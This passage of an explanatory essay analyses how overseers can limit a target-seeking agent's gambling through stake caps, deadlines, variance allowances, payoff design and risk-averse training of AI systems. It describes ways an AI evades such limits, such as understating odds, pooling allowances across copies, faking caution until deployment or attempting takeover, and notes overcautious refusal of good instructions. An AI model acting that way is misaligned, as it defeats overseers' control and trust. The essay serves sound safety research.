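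Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972), in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, showed that capped bold play is not always the best plan when the target isn't a whole multiple of the cap. Schweinsberg (2005), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, explains why. Suppose the target is 100, the cap is 30 and the agent has 49. If it stakes 30 and loses, it has 19, and three wins in a row take it to 38, 68 and 98, just short of the target. If it stakes 29 and loses, it has 20, and three wins take it to 40, 70 and 100. When wins are rare enough, the smaller stake is better. Schweinsberg proves that if the cap is an irrational fraction of the target, from some holdings staking slightly less than bold play would is better at any unfavourable odds.

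This means an overseer who simulates capped bold play can underestimate a clever agent's chance of reaching the target. But loosening the cap never lowers that chance, so the overseer can still bound it. With a cap of 30, the chance from 40 must lie between 0.338, the chance with a cap of 20, and 0.365, the chance with no cap.

A much larger problem is that the agent may not be confined to even-money bets. Yao, in *Explicit Optimal Strategy for the Vardi Casino with Limited Playing Time*, studies a casino that offers every possible odds and takes the same average cut of each unit staked. The best plan for at most $n$ bets is to split the money into $n$ stakes and bet them one after another at the same long odds, each sized so that one win reaches the target. With a holding of $f$ as a fraction of the target and a cut of $c$, it succeeds with probability

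$$1 - \bigl[c + (1-c)(1-f)^{1/n}\bigr]^n.$$

For $f = 0.4$, $c = 1/19$ and $n = 51$ this is 0.384. The stakes rise from 0.60 to just under 1, at odds of about 99 to 1. So an agent with a cap of 1 does better here than an uncapped agent does at the even-money table. Chen and colleagues cite a thesis by John Lou which found that a choice of odds adds very little for a gambler without a cap. In this example it adds only about 0.02 without a cap, but with a cap of 1 it raises the chance of reaching the target from 0.002 to 0.384.

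A limit on stakes therefore has to cap what a single action can win as well as what it can lose. Cheap long shots are also easy to find outside casinos, such as options that pay only if a share price doubles.

Limits on stakes may also work differently on agents that calculate poorly. Lee and colleagues had LLaMA-3.1-8B, an older and fairly weak model, play a slot machine under several betting rules. It went bankrupt in 2% to 5% of games when its stake was fixed and in 85% when it could choose a new stake every round. It usually quit after its first loss with a fixed stake, but played about 16 rounds when it could choose. When they repeated the comparison, bankruptcy rose from 6% to 82% for LLaMA and from 1% to 15% for Gemma-2-9B, partly because the models often placed no bet under the fixed-stake rule. A threshold agent wouldn't quit after one loss, so these results are better evidence about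 chasing losses than about the running example.

### Adding a deadline

A deadline works well with a cap on stakes, because an agent limited to small bets needs a long time to get from 40 to 100. If it can make only 100 fair bets of 1, its chance of reaching 100 is less than one in a billion.

To show this, imagine that the agent carries on betting after it reaches 100. It must at some point be 60 ahead. If it ends at least 60 ahead, it has won 80 or more of its 100 bets. It may also reach 60 and then fall back, but from that point each sequence of wins and losses is as likely as its mirror image. Falling back therefore has the same probability as ending more than 60 ahead, which takes 81 wins or more. So

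$$P = P(\text{at least 80 wins}) + P(\text{at least 81 wins}) \approx 5.6 \times 10^{-10} + 1.4 \times 10^{-10} = 6.9 \times 10^{-10}.$$

Going broke doesn't affect the result, because losing 40 and then winning 100 would take 140 bets.

The table gives the chance of reaching 100 from 40 with fair even-money bets.

| Bets allowed | Bold play | Bets of 10 | Bets of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
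| 10 | 0.399 | 0.065 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.0000000007 |
| 1,000 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.058 |

Without a cap on stakes, a deadline barely lowers the agent's chance of reaching its target, because bold play achieves most of that chance within three bets. At the roulette table, the agent's probability of success is 0.342 with three bets and 0.365 with unlimited time. Yao credits Aryeh Dvoretzky with showing that bold play is still the best strategy under a deadline for even-money bets at fair or unfavourable odds.

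A deadline alone can also make a careful agent take large risks. Ekhad and Zeilberger consider a player who wins 60% of even-money bets and wants to turn 100 into 200. If the player bets 1 at a time, success is almost certain but takes 500 rounds on average. If the player stakes about a tenth of the current total each time, the player succeeds with probability 99.99% in about 45 rounds. If there is time for only one bet, the player has to stake everything and succeeds 60% of the time.

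They also give a method for calculating the best plan when time is short. Let $f(i, T)$ be the best chance of reaching $N$ from $i$ with $T$ bets left. Adding a cap $L$ to their formula gives

$$f(i,T) = \max_{1 \le s \le \min(i,\,N-i,\,L)} \bigl[(1-p)\,f(i-s,\,T-1) + p\,f(i+s,\,T-1)\bigr],$$

where $f(N,T) = 1$ and $f(i,0) = 0$ below the target. A computer can fill in these values starting from $T = 0$. An overseer who knows the available bets can use this to test a cap and a deadline together, including the awkward caps for which bold play isn't optimal.

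The deadline has to be measured in bets, or other risky actions, rather than minutes, because a program that trades through an automated market can make thousands of small bets before anyone has read an alert.

### Limiting variance

Stake caps and deadlines restrict only particular kinds of bet, while a limit on the variance of the final total restricts every fair gamble, whatever its odds or number of steps.

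If a fair gamble either gains $g$ or loses $l$, its variance is $g \times l$. The full gamble from 40 to either 100 or 0 gains 60 or loses 40, so its variance is 2,400. A bet of 1 at even money has a variance of 1, but a bet of 1 at 99 to 1 has a variance of 99. A limit on variance therefore restricts long shots that a cap on stakes would allow.

The variances of successive fair gambles add up, even if the agent chooses each gamble after seeing the earlier results, because the average gain from the next gamble is zero whatever those results were. An overseer can therefore give the agent a total variance allowance $V$ and deduct each gamble's variance before the agent enters it.

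Let $G$ be the agent's total gain, which has an average of 0 and a variance of at most $V$. For any $u > 0$, the square $(G+u)^2$ is never negative, and it is at least $(60+u)^2$ whenever the agent gains 60 or more. It follows that

$$P(G \ge 60) \le \frac{E[(G+u)^2]}{(60+u)^2} \le \frac{V + u^2}{(60+u)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $u = V/60$, where it becomes

$$P(G \ge 60) \le \frac{V}{V + 3600}.$$

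This is Cantelli's inequality. Setting $V = 2400$ gives 0.4, the agent's chance of reaching the target with the unrestricted fair gamble. To keep that chance under 1%, the overseer needs $V$ below $3600/99$, or about 36.

No smaller bound would hold for all fair gambles. An agent with an allowance of 36.4 can risk 0.61 for a 1% chance of gaining 60, which uses the whole allowance. But if every gamble can gain or lose at most 1, the overseer can be much more generous. A related result, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, limits the chance of gaining 60 in $n$ such gambles to

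$$e^{-3600/(2n)},$$

which stays below 1% up to $n = 390$. With Cantelli's inequality alone, the overseer would have to stop the agent after 36 bets of 1, when it could not yet have gained 60 even by winning them all.

The right allowance depends on how far the agent is from its target.

| Holding | Still needed | Best chance with an allowance of 36 | Allowance that keeps the chance at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
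| 10 | 90 | 0.4% | 82 |
| 40 | 60 | 1.0% | 36 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.3% | 4.0 |
| 90 | 10 | 26% | 1.0 |
| 99 | 1 | 97% | 0.01 |

An overseer who doesn't know the target can't calculate the last column, so an agent just short of it may still gamble with very good odds. But the allowance limits the damage. To gain 1 with a probability of 97%, the agent with 99 risks losing 36 instead of everything it has. Cantelli's inequality also applies to losses, so with an allowance of 36 the chance of losing 50 or more is at most 36/2536, or about 1.4%.

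Limiting variance avoids some of the problems with limiting entropy. The shop agent whose total is equally likely to be any whole number from 120 to 127 has 3 bits of entropy but a variance of only 5.25, so it could go on working under a variance limit. The agent that could run up a debt of 10,000 had a fair gamble with a 99.4% chance of success and almost no entropy, but the gamble gains 60 or loses 10,040, so its variance is about 602,000.

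All of this applies to gambles that are fair or worse. Work that earns money moves the agent's average towards the target. If its ordinary work will bring in 55 on average, it needs only 5 more to reach the target, and a variance allowance of 36 permits up to a 59% chance of success.

### Bounds on a portfolio

Investors trade continuously, so counting their bets makes little sense, but a fund can limit the share of its money in risky assets. *Nonconcave utility maximization with portfolio bounds* (Dai, Kou and colleagues, 2022) studies how such limits affect investors whose payoff curve isn't concave, including those who only want to reach a goal.

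Without limits, these investors can achieve the value given by the concave envelope. Qian and Yang (2023), in *Non-Concave Utility Maximization with Transaction Costs*, explain how. Shortly before the deadline, an investor whose wealth is where the envelope lies above the payoff curve borrows or sells short on an enormous scale. This makes the variance large enough to move the investor's wealth almost at once to a point where the two curves meet.

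If the fund limits both borrowing and short-selling, the investor can't do this, and Dai and colleagues proved that the envelope solution no longer holds in general. Qian, Dai and colleagues, in *Non-Concave Utility Maximization without the Concavification Principle*, give a formula for what remains possible close to the deadline. If the share of wealth in the stock must stay between $d$ and $u$, the chance of reaching 100 from $x$ with time $\tau$ left is roughly

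$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(x/100)}{m\,\sigma\sqrt{\tau}}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the stock's volatility, $m$ is the larger of $u$ and $-d$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a stock with a volatility of 30% a year, one month to go and no borrowing or short-selling. An investor with 99 has a chance of about 0.91, and one with 90 about 0.22. An investor with 40 has practically none, compared with 0.4 from an unrestricted fair gamble. So the limits do prevent gambles that would need a large move in a short time, but they leave most of the temptation just below the target.

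The investors in these models adapt to the limits in ways that an overseer should expect from a capable agent. They take more risk before a limit starts to bind, because they know they won't be able to catch up later. They may also bet against a stock that rises on average. If the fund allows short positions of up to twice the investor's wealth but long positions of only up to the investor's wealth, the largest short position has twice the volatility of the largest long one, and an investor far behind can value that volatility more than a good average return. Similarly, an article from the CFA Institute concludes that when ordinary investors can't borrow or sell short and need a higher return than any efficient portfolio offers, their best chance of reaching their goal comes from more variance, even at a lower average return.

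The limits have to apply in both directions. Qian and Yang cite earlier work by Bian and others showing that the envelope solution still holds when only one side is limited, because the investor can create unlimited variance on the other. A fund that bans short-selling but allows unlimited borrowing therefore removes none of the reward for gambling.

Charging a fee for each trade is a gentler restriction. Qian and Yang study a fee proportional to the amount traded, which makes a huge last-minute position too expensive. Investors respond by building a large position earlier and holding it. They can end up borrowing much more than under fixed limits, because nothing caps the size of the position. An overseer who relies on fees should look for large positions well before the deadline.

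### How these limits fail

Deducting a gamble's variance from an allowance requires an estimate of the odds. When the plant agent skips the pump's service, it accepts a 20% chance of losing 80, which has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × 80² = 1,024. If the overseer relies on the agent's own estimate and the agent puts the chance at 0.5%, the variance appears to be only 32, which fits within an allowance of 36. The agent could give such a low estimate without lying. If it consults several forecasts and its training rewarded reaching the target, it may have learned to use the most optimistic one.

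Estimates of variance from past results can also miss the risk when losses are rare. Oz, the fund manager who sold insurance against an event with a 10% chance, has a 59% chance of five good years in a row. His returns in those years are identical, so their measured variance is zero, although his fund's value at the end of any one year has a standard deviation of about $33 million. Simulations can miss rare losses too. For the gamble that gains 60 or loses 10,040, there is a 55% chance that a hundred simulated runs won't include a loss. If they don't, the gamble looks like a safe way to earn 60.

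When an action could cause a very large loss, limiting the worst possible result is better than relying on an estimated probability. The overseer can do this by giving the agent an account that can't go below zero, or by denying it the authority to sign contracts with open-ended liabilities. The overseer can set such limits without estimating odds, but has to list what the agent could lose and may miss something.

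Limits on single actions do little if the agent can act often. An agent that may take any action with a variance of up to 1 can still make fair bets of 1 until it has 0 or 100, and without a deadline it reaches 100 with probability 0.4. The same problem arises if the allowance resets every day, or if many copies of an agent work towards one shared target. For example, 67 copies with an allowance of 36 each have a combined allowance of just over 2,400.

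Adding the variances of separate bets can also understate the total variance. If ten copies of an agent each bet 1 on the same event at even odds, their variances add up to 10, but together they have made a bet of 10, which has a variance of 100. An overseer therefore needs to keep one account for all the copies and treat bets on the same event as a single bet.

The most awkward difficulty is that useful work is also risky. Even a serviced pump has a 2% chance of breaking down and costing 80, which is a variance of 125, so the plant could not run under an allowance of 36. If the overseer raises the allowance to 125, the agent could insure the pump, which removes the ordinary risk, and use the whole allowance on a gamble with up to a 3.4% chance of gaining 60.

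Comparing a plan's variance with that of normal practice works better here than setting a fixed limit. An overseer could require the agent to justify any plan that is much riskier than normal practice, such as skipping the service, which has about eight times the variance of paying for it. Some work, such as a new research project, has no normal practice to compare against. The overseer may then have to accept a generous limit on variance and control the agent's losses by deciding how much money to give it.

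## Changing the payoff so that gambling does not pay

A threshold agent with limits on its stakes, time or variance still wants to gamble and will use whatever the limits allow. The alternative is to remove the motive by giving the agent a payoff that rises in a straight line or flattens out as its total grows. No fair gamble can then raise its average payoff, so the overseer doesn't have to list the gambles it might find.

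### Paying for partial success

Barron and colleagues work out what this costs the person who sets the payoff. In their model, an owner offers an agent a contract that sets the agent's pay for every possible output. If the agent accepts, four things happen.

1. The agent decides how hard to work. Extra effort costs it something and raises average output.
2. It sees an interim output $x$, which depends partly on luck. The owner sees neither the effort nor $x$.
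3. It may add any fair noise to $x$ at no cost. In other words, it can pick any lottery over final outputs whose average is $x$.
4. The owner sees the final output and pays what the contract says.

The agent can pay the owner only up to a limit, and output can't fall below some minimum. Each side is either risk-averse or risk-neutral. The owner can't ask the agent to report $x$ before it gambles. Barron and colleagues think this is realistic because an owner can rarely identify the moment when the agent knows how it is doing but hasn't yet gambled.

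An agent that can gamble has an expected payoff, from any interim output, equal to the concave envelope of the contract's payoff at that output. Suppose the owner offers a bonus of 1 for reaching 100. An agent with an interim output of 40 takes a fair gamble between 0 and 100 and earns 0.4 on average. The owner could instead pay the envelope itself, which is $y/100$ for every final output $y$ up to 100 and 1 above that. The agent then gets 0.4 for certain by delivering the 40. Its expected payoff from each interim output is the same as before, so it works just as hard. The owner still pays 0.4 and receives 40 on average, but no longer has a 60% chance of receiving nothing.

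The same replacement works for any contract. It never hurts a risk-neutral owner and benefits a risk-averse one. If the agent is risk-averse, the owner also saves money, because the agent will accept a sure payment smaller than the lottery's average. So the owner can always do at least as well with a contract that makes the agent's payoff concave in output.

### Why a straight line is best, and what it costs

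If the agent is risk-neutral, the best contract is one where pay rises in a straight line with output. An owner who didn't have to worry about gambling would pay only for the very highest outputs, since they are the best evidence of hard work, but such a contract makes the agent gamble. Among the contracts that don't, a straight line motivates the agent best. Suppose a line replaces a contract that flattens out, starting from the same pay at the worst output and giving the agent the same expected pay. The line pays less for low outputs and more for high ones, so the agent has more to gain from working hard and the owner is better protected when output is low.

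An example shows the cost. Suppose effort $a$ produces an average output of $a$ and costs the agent $a^2/200$. An agent working for itself would choose $a = 100$, where one more unit of effort costs as much as it produces. Now suppose that the agent works for an owner, that its pay can't be negative and that output can't fall below $-L$. To get effort $a$, the owner needs a line with slope $a/100$. The line has to start from zero pay at $-L$, so the average pay is $a(a+L)/100$ and the owner keeps

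$$a - \frac{a(a+L)}{100},$$

which is highest at $a = 50 - L/2$.

| Worst possible output | Effort the owner chooses to pay for | What the owner keeps on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 |
| −50 | 25 | 6.25 |
| −80 | 10 | 1 |
| −100 | 0 | 0 |

Barron and colleagues prove more generally that effort is never higher than the efficient level and falls towards zero as the worst outcome gets worse. An operator who stops the agent from running up debts therefore also makes it cheaper to reward honest effort.

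A straight-line payoff has another drawback if the owner needs 100, for example to repay a loan. It rewards the agent for delivering 80, which is no use to this owner. Barron and colleagues show that a straight line is still the best contract for a risk-neutral agent, even when the owner likes risk. The agent is then indifferent between all fair gambles, so it is willing to take whichever one the owner prefers, or none.

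That indifference to fair gambles is weak protection if nobody monitors the agent, because an agent with a linear payoff will risk everything on a gamble that is even slightly favourable. It has a reason to refuse such a gamble only if its payoff flattens out as the outcome improves.

If the agent is risk-averse, its satisfaction has to be a concave function of output, but its pay may curve upward. The best contract typically makes satisfaction rise in a straight line wherever the owner would otherwise want it to curve upward, and lets it flatten elsewhere. The owner has to know how the agent values money to write such a contract.

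### Charging for variance

An overseer who can't change the payoff could charge the agent for risk. Suppose the agent has a payoff curve $v$ and pays a price $c$ for each unit of variance in its final total. If it holds $x$ and enters a fair gamble with final total $Y$, the variance is $E[Y^2] - x^2$. The gamble is worth

$$E[v(Y)] - c\,\bigl(E[Y^2] - x^2\bigr),$$

and refusing it is worth $v(x)$. So the agent gambles if

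$$E\bigl[v(Y) - cY^2\bigr] > v(x) - cx^2.$$

The same function, $v(y) - cy^2$, appears on both sides, so no fair gamble benefits the agent from any starting holding if and only if that function is concave. If it is not concave, a fair gamble with two outcomes can raise the function's average from some starting holding.

With a threshold objective, $v$ jumps from 0 to 1 at the target. Subtracting a smooth curve leaves the jump in place, and a concave curve can't jump upward between its endpoints. So no finite penalty removes the incentive to gamble at every holding.

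For an agent at a known distance $d$ below the target, there is a price that works. By Cantelli's inequality, a fair gamble that reaches the target with probability $P$ has a variance of at least $d^2P/(1-P)$. The agent's net gain is therefore at most

$$P - c\,d^2\,\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

At $c = 1/d^2$ this equals $-P^2/(1-P)$, which is negative for every gamble with any chance of success. If $c$ is any lower, a gamble with a small enough $P$ is still worth taking. The agent with 40 is 60 short, so the smallest $c$ that deters every gamble is 1/3600.

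An overseer who sets the penalty on variance by considering only the most obvious gamble will set it too low. The full gamble from 40 to 100 or 0 adds 0.4 to the agent's expected payoff and has a variance of 2,400, so a penalty of 1/6000 per unit of variance makes it break even. But under that penalty, the agent still comes out ahead by 0.05 with a smaller gamble that reaches 100 with probability 0.225 and otherwise drops to 22.5.

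The penalty also applies to ordinary work. When the plant runs with a serviced pump, rare breakdowns give the total a variance of 125. The last column of the table shows the resulting penalty, which can be compared with the value of 1 for reaching the target.

| Holding | Price per unit of variance that deters every gamble | Charge for the serviced pump |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.00028 | 0.035 |
| 80 | 0.0025 | 0.31 |
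| 90 | 0.01 | 1.25 |
| 99 | 1 | 125 |

When the agent has about 90 or more, a variance penalty high enough to stop the gambling would also make running the plant pointless. If the overseer leaves the penalty at 1/3600, an agent with 99 can still gain 0.97 by gambling, after subtracting the penalty.

A small penalty on variance works much better if the overseer can also smooth the payoff. Suppose the payoff $v(y)$ is $(y/100)^2$ up to 100, and 1 above that. With a penalty of $c = 1/10{,}000$ per unit of variance, $v(y) - cy^2$ is zero up to 100 and then falls. This is concave, so no gamble leaves the agent better off, whatever amount it starts with. An agent with 40 gets 0.16 by keeping its money. Staking it all on a 40% chance of 100 gives an average payoff of 0.4 minus a penalty of 0.24, which is also 0.16.

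In their section on costly risk-taking, Barron and colleagues reach the same condition by taking the cost of gambling as given and looking for the best contract. This is a private cost to the agent, such as the time a portfolio manager spends looking for risky investments that investors won't notice. It is $E[d(Y)] - d(x)$ for some upward-bending function $d$, and it equals the variance if $d(y) = y^2$. The best contract is a straight line plus $d(y)$, so pay may bend upward only as much as $d$ does, and it straightens as the cost of gambling falls. The payoff $(y/100)^2$ has this shape up to the target. Liu (2025), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection*, studies an agent that can choose any distribution of output at a cost. When riskier distributions cost the agent more, the employer prefers to induce an output with no randomness.

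In these models, taking risk automatically lowers the agent's payoff. But an overseer who penalizes variance must first measure it, which is as hard as measuring it to enforce a cap.

### Training AI systems to be risk-averse

Designers can give a trained AI system a payoff curve only indirectly, by training it to behave as if it had that curve. In a June 2026 proposal from Forethought, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill suggest training AI systems to be risk-averse about the resources they own. They focus mainly on a much larger gamble than the one in the running example. An AI with goals its developers didn't intend might try to seize control of the world because it would lose little if it failed. They propose paying such systems for their work and making them cautious enough to prefer a small payment to the gamble.

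Forethought's example uses the utility $u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}$ for wealth $w$ in dollars. The AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success. Success would give it so much that its utility is almost 1, and failure would leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, humans have promised to pay it $x$ dollars, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they keep the promise. It cooperates if

$$0.51\,\bigl(1 - e^{-0.01x}\bigr) > 0.5, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad x > 100 \ln 51 \approx 393.2.$$

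An offer of \$394 is therefore enough. If the AI discounts later payments by 10% a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. An AI with linear utility would need to be offered more than half of everything it could seize.

The AI doesn't have to be this cautious. With 0.000001 in place of 0.01, it is close to risk-neutral about gambles of a thousand dollars, and the necessary offer is about \$3.9 million, which might still be affordable if the system is very capable. But the payment has to be more likely than a successful rebellion, so no offer works if the AI is almost certain it would win. Forethought hopes that earlier, less powerful systems will have helped solve the problem by then.

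Forethought recommends this curve partly because it makes training easier. Adding a fixed amount of wealth multiplies every $e^{-0.01w}$ by the same factor, so the AI ranks gambles the same way however rich it is. Trainers can therefore tell which choice is correct without knowing what the AI already owns or expects to receive.

Caution about its own money doesn't stop an AI from gambling for a target, though. Suppose it receives \$100 if the plant's account reaches 100 and nothing otherwise. It can end up with only two amounts, so it does best by maximizing the chance of the larger one, however its utility curves between them. To prevent this, the owner has to make the AI's utility concave in the account, as in Barron and colleagues' model. With Forethought's curve, a payment of $-100\ln(1 - y/200)$ for a final total $y$ below 200 gives the AI a utility gain proportional to $y$. It earns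 about \$22 for a total of 40 and \$69 for 100, so its pay rises faster than the total, yet no fair gamble with the account makes it better off. Forethought suggests adjusting pay this way when a user wants a cautious AI to be risk-neutral with the user's money, and compares it to the bonuses hedge funds give their traders.

One of the training methods Forethought proposes has the same limitation. During ordinary reinforcement learning, it pays the AI according to a formula that makes the AI's expected utility rise and fall with its expected reward, but it doesn't change the reward. If the task is pass or fail, the AI still learns to maximize its chance of passing, by gambling if necessary.

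### From small stakes to large ones

In training, developers can't safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world, so the proposal depends on whether caution learned from small gambles carries over to high stakes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, July 2026) tested this by training language models on choices between gambles with prizes of up to \$100 and then offering them choices with astronomically large prizes. The options included a safe one called "cooperate", which the example utility favours, and a risky one with a higher average payoff.

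They compared several methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to imitate 1,000 worked answers that applied the example utility. Tie training replaced 300 of these with answers to questions in which two or three options were equally good. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained the model on 600 pairs of answers to prefer the risk-averse answer to the risk-neutral one. Activation steering changed the model's internal activity while it ran.

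| Method | Share of astronomical-stakes questions on which the model cooperated |
|---|---|
| No training | about 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 70% |
| Tie training | about 70% |
| DPO | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

The training carried over a long way, since the prizes in the test were up to 98 orders of magnitude larger than those in training. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models, including Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. They also trained a model to score answers, and it ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time, although recognizing a good answer is easier than producing one. An AI that cooperates 70% of the time will soon rebel, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

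In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (September 2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues repeated three of these methods on four newer models and added one of their own. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the example utility. A copy of the model with the description in its prompt acted as the teacher. The model being trained answered 960 everyday questions about risky decisions, and the training moved its word choices towards the teacher's. None of these questions used the test's format.

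The table gives the percentage of astronomical-stakes questions on which each model chose the option that the example utility favours.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuning | Tie training | DPO | Character training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.5 | 68.5 | 46.4 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 4.0 | 63.3 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 38.5 | 31.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.5 | 33.5 | 86.5 | 3.5 | 96.5 |

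No method worked on all four models. Results from the July recipes ranged from 3.5% to 86.5%, and a developer couldn't have guessed which recipe would suit which model. The last column also somewhat overstates the results, because it shows only the best of twelve character descriptions for each model, which Dhoot and colleagues picked by scores on this test and two similar ones.

The highest score in the table partly reflects a general reluctance to gamble. In another test, Gemma 4 31B with this character training turned down all 64 gambles that an agent with the example utility would accept. When asked how much of a budget to put into a favourable gamble, it always answered zero, usually without any calculation. The tie-trained version of the same model accepted all 64 and still cooperated on 86.5% of the astronomical questions, which makes it the more useful of the two.

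The results on other people's money matter more for an agent that manages somebody else's account. Character training raised Gemma 4 31B's rate of cautious choices from 23% to 81% in questions about its own computing time, but only from 21% to 26% when the money belonged to a user. With tie training, the same model made the cautious choice with the user's money 81% of the time.

Character training also made all four models more likely, on average, to say they preferred a smaller reward now to a larger one later. On Qwen3.8-27B, the rate rose from 33% to between 68% and 78%, depending on the description. This could work against the purpose of the training, because Jarne Ornia and colleagues found that agents with little left to lose gamble more when they plan only a few rounds ahead.

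All these choices were between hypothetical gambles, with no real payoffs. The target behaviour is also stranger than ordinary caution. In one question, an agent with \$70,000 chooses between an 86% chance of gaining \$28,000 and a 78% chance of gaining \$890,000, and loses everything if the gamble fails. The example utility function favours the first gamble, although its average gain is about \$14,000, compared with about \$679,000 for the second.

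### Objections to relying on trained caution

The most serious objection is that the trained attitude may not hold when it matters. An AI that understands its situation could also pretend to be risk-averse until its developers deploy it. Forethought accepts these risks but thinks they are smaller than with other training goals. The AI would only need to match the curve roughly, and developers can partly test whether the attitude holds at higher stakes, for instance by training on prizes below \$1,000 and testing on prizes up to \$100,000. Forethought also expects AI systems to learn risk aversion quickly, perhaps before they know enough to fake it, and cites an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from 32 examples. Dhoot and colleagues' results on speed are less encouraging. Their Gemma models changed little over the first few million words or word-pieces of training,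 and their Qwen models improved early and then stopped improving.

Another objection is that money is worth only what it can buy. Suppose the AI wants a machine that costs 100 and has no other use for money. Its payoff then jumps at 100, and the 40 in its account is again useful only for gambling. The entrepreneurs in Hopenhayn and Vereshchagina's model gamble for a similar reason, since running a business is better for them than taking a job only above a certain level of wealth.

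Forethought's closest reply is that training on money also shapes what the AI ultimately wants. An AI that understands prices and acts sensibly will be risk-averse about money only if its underlying goals make it so. But Forethought's illustration assumes that money converts into what the AI wants at a constant rate. If some purchases are indivisible, the training can correct only for those the AI knew about at the time, and a new indivisible purchase could make gambling worthwhile again. Other uses for money help only if the AI cares enough about them. Suppose it gives weight $k$ to ordinary spending, which it values by the example curve, and weight $1-k$ to owning the machine, which it values at 1. If it wins the full gamble and buys the machine, it has nothing left for ordinary spending, so it prefers to keep its 40 only if $k$ is above about 0.55. A more direct remedy is to make the purchase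 divisible, for example by renting the AI the machine for 40% of the month at a price of 40.

Too much caution can also make an AI misbehave. Suppose it can cooperate for a 51% chance of \$394 or steal \$10 with a 99% chance of success. With the example utility function, it cooperates. If the 0.01 in the curve were above about 0.07, it would steal, because the chance of getting something would matter more than the amount. Making an AI as risk-averse as possible would therefore replace one kind of misbehaviour with another.

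A cautious AI may also refuse good instructions. If it cares about human welfare, it might reject a plan that would almost certainly help people a great deal but slightly raise the risk of a terrible outcome. Forethought replies that paying the AI reduces this problem, because it can spend the money on making a catastrophe slightly less bad. If it is more than 50% sure it can do this, it will follow instructions that double the risk, and at 90% it will accept a tenfold increase. But when the risk is already tiny, an ordinary instruction might multiply it by 1,000, and the AI would then have to be more than 99.9% sure. Forethought therefore advises against giving a risk-averse AI the goal of maximizing welfare without also training it to respect rules and instructions.
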